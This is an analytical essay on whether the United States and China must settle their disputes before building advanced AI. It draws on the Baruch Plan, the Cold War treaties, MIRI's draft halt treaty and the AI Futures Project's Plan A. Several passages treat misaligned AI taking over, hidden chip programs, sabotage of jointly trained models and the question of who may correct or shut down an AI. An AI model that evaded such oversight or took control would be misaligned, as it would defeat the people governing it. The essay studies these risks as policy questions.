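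Supporters of the Protocol can fairly say that it was never tried, but the reasons for its rejection weaken their case. Britain had less to fear from a ruling than most countries did, and it refused largely because it would have had to help enforce rulings against others. Compulsory arbitration between great powers needs countries willing to enforce the rulings, and a country that distrusts its rivals too much to disarm may also distrust them too much to rely on their help with enforcement.

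### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb under certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented them to a United Nations commission on June 14. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made explosive material, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the authority could study atomic explosives, so that it would always know more than anyone trying to cheat.

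The proposal built on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had deliberately avoided the questions of punishment and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch thought those questions mattered most. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, too soon for a long argument about how to respond. He therefore wanted fixed penalties, and wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over them. He said a country would not surrender a winning weapon without "more than words to reassure it", and suggested that the guarantee might have to extend to war itself.

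Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, describes his proposal for a treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons at once.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | An international authority takes control of dangerous atomic work | All states ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
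| **Existing bombs** | The United States gives them up in stages, once controls are working | Their owner destroys them within three months |
| **Violations** | States punish them, and no country has a veto | States pass their own penal laws within six months, and the Security Council, with its veto, decides on sanctions |

Gromyko maintained that only cooperation between nations could guarantee peace and that no inspection could, as Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied with a counterexample from history, reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. He recalled that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and bacterial warfare in 1925, but all the major states had continued their research and kept large stocks.

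Each country proposed an order of steps that put the risk on the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Moving in stages could have reduced both risks, but someone would have had to rule that one stage was complete and the next could begin.

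The Soviet Union had no reason to regard a majority of the United Nations as a neutral judge. When the commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, ten members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch thought the veto would let violators escape punishment, while the Soviet Union saw it as its only protection in a body where the United States nearly always had the votes. The two governments needed an accepted way to settle disputes before they could agree on atomic control, but much of their disagreement was about what that way should be.

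The gap narrowed a little. In cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Molotov asked Stalin to accept permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed on November 9, 1946. But Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that he would never have given it up. If Gromyko was right, no order of steps would have worked. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, also blames the American side for relying too much on its technical design and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

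### Disarmament with world courts

The superpowers returned to the idea in September 1961, when John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, agreed on a joint statement of principles. The goal was general and complete disarmament under international control. States would reduce their forces in balanced stages, so that none gained an advantage at any point, and "reliable procedures for the peaceful settlement of disputes" would accompany the reductions. The inspectors would not be subject to a veto. The General Assembly welcomed the statement unanimously.

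This was a remarkable amount for the two governments to sign in the year of the Berlin Wall, but it only set out what a future agreement should contain. The statement did not specify the procedures or who would run them. McCloy and Zorin could not agree on what the inspectors might look at. McCloy wanted them to check not just the weapons each side destroyed but also those it kept, which Zorin considered spying. The treaty drafts that followed in 1962 were never adopted.

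Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, had already worked out what reliable procedures might look like. Their *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article. The International Court of Justice would have compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes. A World Equity Tribunal would deal with disputes that the law could not settle, such as one side's demand to move a legal border it thought unjust. A world police force would back both bodies while every country gave up its armed forces over about a decade.

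The equity tribunal filled the gap Chamberlain had found in the Geneva Protocol, and the police force addressed his objection about enforcement. In theory the design also deals with the commitment problem, since a state without an army cannot go back on a ruling. But it requires a force stronger than any country, and governments would have to fear whoever came to control it. No great power adopted the plan. The courts that states have actually used have a more mixed record.

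### Whose wishes would an AI serve?

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, applies the argument to AI. He expects governments to eventually take control of the most advanced projects, and thinks hostility between them would make the result worse. Racing governments would take more risks, be more inclined to build AI as a weapon, and be less willing to build AI that served everybody.

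Tomasik's example of the last point is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, just as we can tell that someone who mistakes a glass of poison for water does not really want to drink it. The AI would then act on the wishes that humanity turned out to share. Tomasik doubts that a government in a cold war would agree to this, because its citizens would ask why the enemy's wishes should count.

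Tomasik adds, however, that a "pure" CEV might come to include Chinese values even if its builders started with Americans alone, because the Americans would presumably become more enlightened along the way. If so, it would matter little who built it. He worries more about cruder methods, such as an ordinary vote on what the AI should value.

The qualification would not reassure a rival government, though. Beijing would have to believe, before it could see the result, that an American AI starting from American wishes would end up treating Chinese people fairly. Even if the philosophical claim were true, the dispute about who should build the AI would remain.

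In the LessWrong discussion of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one commenter made the best case against putting inclusion first, arguing that a CEV that covered only one country but worked properly would lead to a much better outcome than one that went wrong, and that a CEV limited to a few friends and trusted people might be better still. Tomasik answered that everyone else would also prefer an AI that served only themselves and their friends, so including more people was a way to compromise. The reply was that a small secret team would not need to compromise, and that a team racing its rivals would hardly want to include them. But rivals could reason in the same way, so the next comment proposed changing the incentives through explicit agreements, enforced by surveillance. The argument for a narrow CEV is plausible if we only compare outcomes, but a government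 that expected its rival to leave it out would have reason to race, and haste makes the AI more likely to go wrong.

Tomasik's remedies include better verification and a stronger United Nations, with some form of global government in the long run. Draper (2020) makes a more specific proposal in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, that states renounce war before anyone builds a superintelligence. He expects politicians to replace any neutral CEV with their own version of what their people would ideally want, perhaps one shaped by nostalgia for an empire, and he wants the renunciation of war to make this less dangerous.

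His treaty would take effect after 40 countries had ratified it. Each would commit itself to peace in general and choose at least one of five protocols:

- no nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war with the help of a superintelligence
- no conventional war between states
- no declarations that a state of war exists
- a negotiated end to current international conflicts
- a negotiated end to current civil wars

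Draper hopes that the treaty would also influence the AI itself, as evidence that humanity wants peace. He relies on research that found Britain and the United States joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949 partly from self-interest and partly to be in good standing with other countries. The same motives might lead governments to sign a peace treaty, but they are weaker evidence that a government would keep it when breaking it could bring permanent supremacy.

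The treaty adds little to existing ways of settling disputes. A state that thought another had broken its promise not to go to war would complain to the United Nations, where armed enforcement depends on the Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto there, so the treaty would work least well between the two countries that matter most for advanced AI. Baruch objected to the same arrangement in 1946.

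### The regress argument

The difficulty about whose wishes to serve leads to a general argument against using AI as a substitute for settlement. It runs like this:

1. The United States and China have disputes that they cannot settle, so they propose to let a powerful AI decide them.
2. Someone must first tell the AI whose wishes to serve and how to weigh them against each other, and must decide who may correct it or switch it off.
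3. Different answers favor different countries, and both governments know it.
4. The choice of answer is therefore a dispute between them. Because it affects every later decision, it is a larger one than any the AI will handle.
5. They could ask a second AI to settle it, but someone would have to instruct that one too.
6. At some point they must agree on something without an AI's ruling, so a way of reaching such agreements has to come first.

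Simple rules for weighing wishes show how much is at stake in the third step. Counting only the two countries, the shares would be roughly these:

| Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The same for each country | 50% | 50% |
| The same for each person | 20% | 80% |
| In proportion to economic output at market prices | 60% | 40% |

Each rule has a respectable argument behind it, and more than six billion people elsewhere would object to all three.

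Deciding who can correct the AI causes as much trouble. If either government can stop the AI alone, whichever one loses an important decision will stop it. If both must agree, a government that benefits from a mistake can block its correction. The same veto question arose in 1946, and a more capable AI does not resolve it.

The two powers might find it easier to agree on one arbiter than to settle Taiwan, trade and the control of space one by one. Companies often name an arbitrator when they sign a contract, before any dispute arises, because neither knows which side of a dispute it will be on. The same reasoning seems right for states if the arbiter has limited powers. If the arbiter will decide everything permanently, this uncertainty still makes agreement easier, but each side has far more to lose by choosing badly.

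The powers might also divide influence according to strength, so that neither has to persuade the other that the division is fair. In the earlier example, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, they could tell the AI to give A's wishes a weight of 60 percent and B's 40 percent. Both would prefer this to fighting.

But they do have to agree on who would win, and the private information problem can prevent that. They can also disagree about when to fix the weights, because a government that expects to be stronger next year will want to wait until then, while its rival will want to fix them now.

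A lottery does not need an agreed measure of strength if both sides will accept even odds. Powell objected that the loser of a lottery still has an army. An AI strong enough to enforce the result might remove that objection, but only once it was in control. If the draw came before the handover, the loser would know it had lost while it could still fight. The governments might avoid this by having the AI make the draw and reveal the result only after the handover, provided both trusted the draw to be fair.

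The powers could stop the regress with a single agreement on an arbiter, a division or a lottery, without settling all their quarrels. The argument still shows that the AI cannot supply that agreement by ruling on it, and that the agreement must hold during the handover. It is much weaker when applied to a hotline or a fixed limit on computing power, since neither gives anyone a general power to decide.

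### Whether there is time

Even a sound case for settling disputes first would be of little use if AI arrived before the settlement. Baruch's negotiators ran out of time in this way, although two leading American science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had accurately forecast how long the American atomic lead would last. As early as 1944 they predicted three or four years at most. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years into that lead, and Wu records that the United Nations finally suspended its talks on atomic control that November.

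Some forecasters expect AI systems that outdo the best human experts within a few years, and others do not expect them for decades. Two decades might be enough to build a court and let it earn a reputation on small cases, but a few years might not be enough even to agree on its statute. On the shorter timeline, a government that refused to discuss AI until the two powers had settled their disputes would in practice be refusing any agreement.

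Tomasik hoped that governments would start early, while a pause in research would be a small sacrifice and they could see that there was time to negotiate. That hope was reasonable in 2013, but if the shorter forecasts are right, a pause would no longer be a small sacrifice.

Defenders of settlement first can reply that a shortage of time is a reason to delay handing decisions to an AI whose instructions the two sides have not agreed on, because the shortage does not make doing so any safer. Governments could also gain time by slowing AI development, but they would need to agree on the slowdown and check that both sides were keeping to it while their other disputes were still open.

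## The case for limited agreements between rivals

Two American strategists, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961, as the superpowers headed for a confrontation over Berlin. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the cost of preparing for one, and limiting the damage if it comes. Rivals can act on these interests without settling their quarrel. In the terms of Fearon's model, a limited agreement needs a bargaining range only on the matter it covers.

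Schelling and Halperin counted any military cooperation between potential enemies as arms control, and did not assume that fewer weapons were always safer. A government that hides its missiles in submarines has less reason to fire them in a hurry than one that keeps them in the open. Both sides may therefore be safer if each spends more on submarines.

### What the Cold War agreements left open

Over the next eleven years the superpowers signed several agreements of this kind:

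| Agreement | What the two governments promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | To keep a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow | Every dispute they might discuss over it |
| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | To signal their ships' maneuvers and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships | How many warships each could have and where they could sail |
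| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, May 1972 | To defend no more than two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site | How far each could go in testing new kinds of defense |
| Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, May 1972 | To freeze land-based missile launchers and cap those on submarines for five years | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The hotline set up afterward removed that delay. In June 1967, Washington backed Israel and Moscow backed the Arab states at war with it, but President Johnson was still able to use the hotline to explain that American planes were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

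The naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with ships that harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents. But in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about when a warship may pass through another country's coastal waters. The agreement did not cover that question, and the two governments settled it in separate talks the following year.

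The missile treaties left the most room for further competition. Each side could count the other's launchers from space, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. They also set up a consultative commission to discuss suspected breaches. Neither promised to limit warheads, so both went on fitting more of them to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

### Why a rival might keep its word

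No judge or police force enforces such agreements, so they hold only if each side expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each state gets 3 a year if both keep to a limit, 4 if it alone cheats, and 2 if both arm. Suppose the agreement could last ten years but ends as soon as someone discovers a breach. A state that cheats gains 1 a year until it is caught and loses 1 a year after that, because both then arm. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than five years, and nobody could have hidden a new field of missile silos from satellites for that long.

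The calculation fails if the cheating state wins outright before anyone notices, because its rival then has no later chance to punish it. An AI agreement therefore has to expose a breach before it brings a decisive advantage. Two recent proposals try to show in detail how the United States and China could do this.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty that would postpone it, possibly for decades. The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model:

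| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal. Developers could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ operations.

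The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed, a cluster of that size would take about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to pass the level that requires approval, so small violations would be fairly easy.

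To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues think asking owners to come forward would not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding some chips.

A cap on computing power also becomes less effective as AI methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could achieve after four years what would have required 81 times as many operations when the treaty began. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they admit that such a ban would normally be a bad idea. They think interviews and whistleblowers could be used to verify compliance, because probably only thousands or tens of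 thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Washington and Beijing disagree about its status. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not try to settle that dispute. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI. The nuclear precedent is good evidence for their approach, since a plan that had to settle Taiwan's status first might never lead to an agreement on chips.

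The draft's third article sets out how the parties would change the rules. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body and act only by consensus. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

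This works well if the main danger is that someone will raise the limits too soon, because both governments would have to agree. It works badly when a discovery makes the existing limits too loose. Suppose, as before, that a Chinese laboratory finds a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computing power. The technical body could cut the cap to a tenth for thirty days, but Beijing could then restore the old cap by withholding its consent. The ban on research should make such discoveries rarer, but one that happened anyway would leave the two governments bargaining with no agreed way to reach a decision.

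### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow AI down rather than stop it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write it, describes the core of the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has three steps:

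1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and all are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other's chips are doing.

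Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring chips to take another year or two to develop. Until then the countries would use cruder methods. Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the scenario for business readers in *What Is AI 2040?* It begins with the largest owners of chips making public declarations and all new training being paused, though companies could keep running their existing models. Inspectors could start counting chips soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no declared chips left.

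Once the monitoring worked, training would resume under a ceiling on how capable new models could be. The two countries would raise the ceiling together, then hold it for several years once AI matched the best human experts. Companies would have to publish almost all of their research so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods. Governments would begin to hand some decisions to AI only after that pause.

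Plan A is also designed so that neither country would gain by breaking the deal. Each would build its new data centers where the other could destroy them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, mentions switches that would let each country disable the other's chips. If the deal collapsed, the computing power built under it would be lost, so neither side could use it to race faster than before. In Powell's terms, this is meant to prevent the sudden shift in power that makes a promise of restraint worthless.

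### The chips that nobody finds

Alexander reports that the project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. He says a country training a military AI on the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Hamamoto points out that the 98.5 percent figure comes from Alexander's post. In the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

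The project expects an unrestrained race to take about a year to get from AI that automates programming to AI that could seize control. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a hidden program with a tenth of the racers' chips would need ten years for the same work. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so a hidden program with 1.5 percent of them would have 3 million. On that assumption, it would need at least a decade if a racing project would have used at least 30 million, or 15 percent of the total, which seems plausible for a leading project. The hidden program in the scenario is smaller still, with about 500,000.

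This rough check leaves out the research that Plan A requires companies to publish, which a cheat could also use. If methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, two years of published progress would make the hidden chips nine times as productive. Work that had looked like ten years would then take little more than one. The decade of safety therefore depends on controlling methods as well as chips. For this reason, the project would get most of its progress from larger data centers and hold back improvements in method, because a hidden program can copy a method but not a data center.

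One reader raised a similar objection when the AI Futures Project announced the plan on the forum LessWrong. The reader feared that someone would publish a method so efficient that limits on giant data centers would no longer matter, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers could share. A member of the project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

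Tracing the chips may also be harder than the project expects. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and more than the scenario's hidden program has. Beijing could declare these chips if it joined the deal, and by 2029 they would be a small share of the world's total. But Washington could not easily tell whether Beijing had declared all of them.

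### How likely it is, and how long it might last

The members of the AI Futures Project do not expect governments to adopt their plan. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance of adoption at 3 to 15 percent, and the chance of a nearly unrestrained race at 25 to 50 percent. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent.

Even if the deal were adopted, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe would remain. Hamamoto collected higher estimates from individual members, who put the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would take over at 19 to 30 percent. All of these numbers are guesses, as the project says, but even supporters of the deal think it would probably not happen and might fail if it did.

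Alexander thinks the greatest danger of moving too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had been in operation for barely two years when the United States left. The risk of collapse is the main reason the project prefers a slowdown to MIRI's halt. It expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after a period in which researchers had only old models to study.

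MIRI answers that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so the halt must be able to last. The choice between the two designs depends largely on whether it is harder to keep two rivals in an agreement for decades or to make superintelligence safe within one decade.

Whether either country would want the deal depends on who is ahead. The project expects China to accept because it would be losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review on LessWrong, doubts that China would see itself as losing. The review puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That's true, but both countries must want a deal at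 the same time, and each may think it is ahead.

### Who decides when to raise the ceiling

The most serious criticism of Plan A on dispute resolution comes from the same review. Plan A explains in detail how each country would monitor the other and how each could destroy the other's computing power, but it includes almost nothing on how the two would decide what to allow.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. This would be very lucrative, but it would undermine safety tests, because a model could pick up new abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators think it is acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries. More generally, the world in the scenario bans whatever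 most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

The review raises three objections to this. Governments usually sign agreements to narrow what they have to bargain over, but Plan A would leave them bargaining over everything. There is also little reason to expect good decisions from a process that rewards whoever has more power. Finally, the gap may be impossible to fill, because a procedure that satisfied Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

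One of the plan's authors answered that the team had argued about how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. In the meantime, the author said, openness combined with the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise case by case.

This reply is partly right. Private information is a major cause of war in Fearon's account, and two governments that could see each other's data centers would disagree less about who was stronger, though they could still misjudge how much the other cared. The reviewer was unconvinced for a different reason, arguing that the lack of rules would keep governments from signing at all. By joining, each would give its main rival the means to cripple its economy, and the rival might use them in a dispute unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear warning sign, because radar can detect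 missiles in flight, while the sign that AI had become dangerous might be a disputed expert judgment.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that a government might not carry out the threat even if it could. The threat also weakens when more countries catch up. If Europe had some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach, Washington would have to rely on Beijing to destroy the second group.

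Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact under Plan A, rather than just signing one treaty. In the 80,000 Hours interview, written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Their staffs planned the war together every day, even though the two countries had been close to enemies before it and the Soviet Union was spying on the American atomic bomb project.

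The comparison supports him in one respect, since the allies made thousands of joint decisions without a judge. But they were both determined to defeat the same enemy, and they put off the questions that divided them most, such as who would govern Poland. Those questions helped start the Cold War as soon as Germany had lost. Fear of uncontrolled AI would have to unite Washington and Beijing as strongly as the war against Germany united the allies, and for much longer.

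The obvious alternative is a joint regulator with the power to decide. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defense of the plan on LessWrong, argues that a closed body is unlikely to have enough expertise and that trusting a single one is risky. This is a reasonable argument for letting many people examine the evidence, but someone must still decide how to act on it.

AI changes so quickly that fixed limits soon stop meaning what they meant when governments agreed to them. The missile treaties of 1972 avoided much of this problem because launchers were still recognizable as launchers in 1977. Both designs begin as verified limits, the second of the four levels of coordination, but they can stay useful only if the two powers keep making new decisions together, which is the third level. The powers can make a limited agreement without first settling Taiwan, trade and ideology, but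 the case for leaving out a procedure for disputes about the agreement itself is weaker.

### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even though both sides could save resources by doing so, because inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also learn things that help the other side attack. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough to give one side confidence and still safe for the other to allow, and often no such level exists.

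Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991, where the government feared that inspections would expose it to attack. The 1972 treaties largely avoided it by limiting things that satellites could already see.

AI agreements are harder to check without exposing secrets. A camera at the door of a data center can show that no chips have left, and it reveals little about the work inside. But the same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or plan a military operation, and an inspector needs much closer access to tell which. That access might reveal trade secrets, customers' data or military plans, or let a spy copy a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement.

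MIRI's draft tries to limit the exposure by letting inspectors examine code and data only under supervision and barring them from taking away any storage device. Better equipment might help more, if it could prove that chips were following the rules without revealing anything else. The American think tank IFP has recommended that government and industry build a data center that outsiders can fully verify, which would show whether this works in practice.

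Plan A deals with the problem differently. Companies would publish their research, so inspectors would find fewer secrets to steal, and each country would deliberately leave its data centers open to attack. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that governments would find this vulnerability hardest to accept, because a state that relied on AI for its defense would be showing its rival where its most important targets were and giving it a way to destroy them.

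### Technology that states want

Past arms control also gives reason to doubt that governments would limit the AI they value most. Ted Greenwood (1990), in *Why Military Technology Is Difficult to Restrain*, found that arms control had rarely stopped a technology that a state really wanted. The 1972 agreements fit his finding. The superpowers gave up large missile defenses, which many experts thought would not work, but kept the right to use a working technology that put several warheads on each missile.

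This counts more against MIRI's halt than against Plan A, which would let both countries have highly capable AI and even share it with others. But under Plan A the leading country would also have to give up its lead, which may be what it wants most.

Kokotajlo replies that AI differs from earlier weapons because it threatens its owner. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, but that under present conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A president could also use superintelligence to become a dictator, which would be difficult with nuclear weapons. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if its rival did not, and would face something more like a stag hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Limited agreements would then mainly need to provide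 reassurance, which they have done fairly well in the past. If governments instead see superintelligence as a prize they can control, Greenwood's finding is likely to hold for AI too.

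## The case for letting AI supply the settlement

Two companies that distrust each other can still sign a contract because a court will enforce it. Great powers have never had a court that could enforce agreements between them. Some people who work on AI think a capable AI could fill that role. If so, rivals could build the AI first and then use it to settle their disputes.

*Freeing Thucydides*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, argues directly for letting AI supply the settlement. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The Greek historian Thucydides thought Athens had threatened Sparta in this way. The author calls the essay speculative and credits Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, with the idea that AI could end such traps.

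### An enforcer for promises to disarm

Rivals could save a great deal by giving up their armed forces together. But once one has disarmed, the other can break the agreement, so neither will go first. On this view, they lack an enforcer that could catch and punish cheating and safely check each side's secrets.

States have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of military force, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty. But having an enforcer did not prevent war among the American states. Eleven tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, and the war that followed killed more Americans than any other.

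An AI that controlled weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a particular set of rules indefinitely. No human institution can offer such guarantees, because new people take it over and may want something else.

Such an enforcer could prevent the war in the earlier example of shifting power, where B attacked at once and expected 550, although both sides preferred a split of 600 for B and 400 for A. The split failed because A would later have had to hand over 500 of a stake worth 900, when it had a 0.8 chance of winning a war for all of it. Suppose an AI with its own weapons guarantees the split. A keeps 400 if it obeys. If it rebels and has a probability q of winning, it expects 900q − 50, so it obeys as long as q is below one half. The AI therefore only has to cut A's chance of winning from 0.8 to less than 0.5, and B then does better by waiting than by attacking.

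For this to happen, the author says, AIs must be able to construct such a deal, and people must trust the AIs. People would not need to work out the details themselves.

The author expects small agreements to come first and grow, perhaps very quickly, rather than one grand bargain. States that had found an acceptable deal would rather give up force for good than leave the balance open to a later challenge. Past arms control did not grow this way. The treaties of 1972 led to others, but the last of those has expired. The author could fairly answer that those treaties had no enforcer.

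### Would fully rational agents ever fight?

People interested in AI theory had argued online for years about whether very capable AIs would reach a deal. The optimists held that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would estimate each side's chance of winning and divide everything in proportion. If they disagreed about the odds, they could fight over 1 percent of the universe, or simulate a war, and treat the result as binding.

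The two AIs could also merge. They would bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it where both could watch, gradually move their resources to it and then shut themselves down. The joint AI would pursue both sets of goals, with agreed weights. On this view, merging would make sense even with an AI whose only goal was to make paper clips. If a war would destroy a certain amount of resources, both sides would do better to avoid it and spend half that amount on paper clips.

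The skeptics replied with Fearon's two mechanisms. Rationality alone does not let an agent bind its future self, and rational agents still gain by exaggerating their strength.

Inspection could deal with some of this. In the earlier example, A did not know whether war would cost B 10 or 30, so demanding 90 risked war. If B's cost is 10, B should let a trusted inspector confirm it, because A could then demand slightly less than 70, which B would accept rather than fight. If B's cost is 30, B will refuse inspection, but A can guess from the refusal that the cost is 30. Inspection would remove the risk of war in this case, as long as it revealed nothing else.

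But some evidence of strength, like Japan's plan of attack in 1904, loses its value once a rival sees it. An AI might solve this by reading the plan, reporting only the odds of winning and deleting the rest. The optimists suggested something similar, in which one side promises a bigger share if the other's secret turns out to be real. The skeptics pointed out that mentioning a secret already gives something away, and that the secret might be a way of cheating the procedure. To be safe, both sides would want the inspecting AI to control all the relevant weapons before anyone revealed anything, so they would need the joint AI before they could start the bargaining that was supposed to create it.

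Merging also rewards threats. If the joint AI gives more weight to whichever side could do more damage, both sides have a reason to build weapons before the merger.

The skeptics seem to have the stronger argument. One optimist counted the ability to make binding commitments as part of being sufficiently rational. That makes the optimists' claim nearly true by definition, but leaves open whether any real AI would be rational in this sense. The same optimist conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that we know almost nothing about it.

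*Freeing Thucydides* is more cautious. It argues that even AIs with opposite goals should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight, unless one of them values the other's losses for their own sake. Information is a bigger worry, because an inspector can't learn how a model will behave by looking at its weights, the numbers that training produces, and one side could subtly sabotage an AI that the two trained together. The paper answers that verification only has to be good enough. AIs could train a successor jointly, inspect each other's weights or keep them in joint custody, none of which human institutions can do with people's minds. The paper tentatively guesses that sufficiently powerful AIs could verify well enough.

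### How much trust a deal needs

The author thinks people would come to trust AIs by relying on them. As armies and economies became automated, a leader would already depend on AI systems for critical work, and those same systems would explain why a deal was better than the alternative.

This explains why a president might trust an American AI, but not why China's leaders would. An AI that has served one government loyally for years would make a poor neutral enforcer. The argument is stronger if each government trusts its own AI to judge whether a joint one is safe.

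The author adds that neither side needs to trust the AI completely, because the deal only has to beat the alternative. The confidence required can still be high. In the example, B expects 550 from war and 600 from a deal that works. If a faulty AI would leave B with nothing, B must be about 92 percent sure that the AI will work. On the same assumption, A, which expects 350 from war and 400 from a working deal, must be about 88 percent sure.

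A more destructive war would lower both figures. But states that fail to reach a deal don't always go to war. In the 1950s the United States preferred an uneasy peace to attacking the Soviet Union, and a state in that position has less reason to gamble on an AI.

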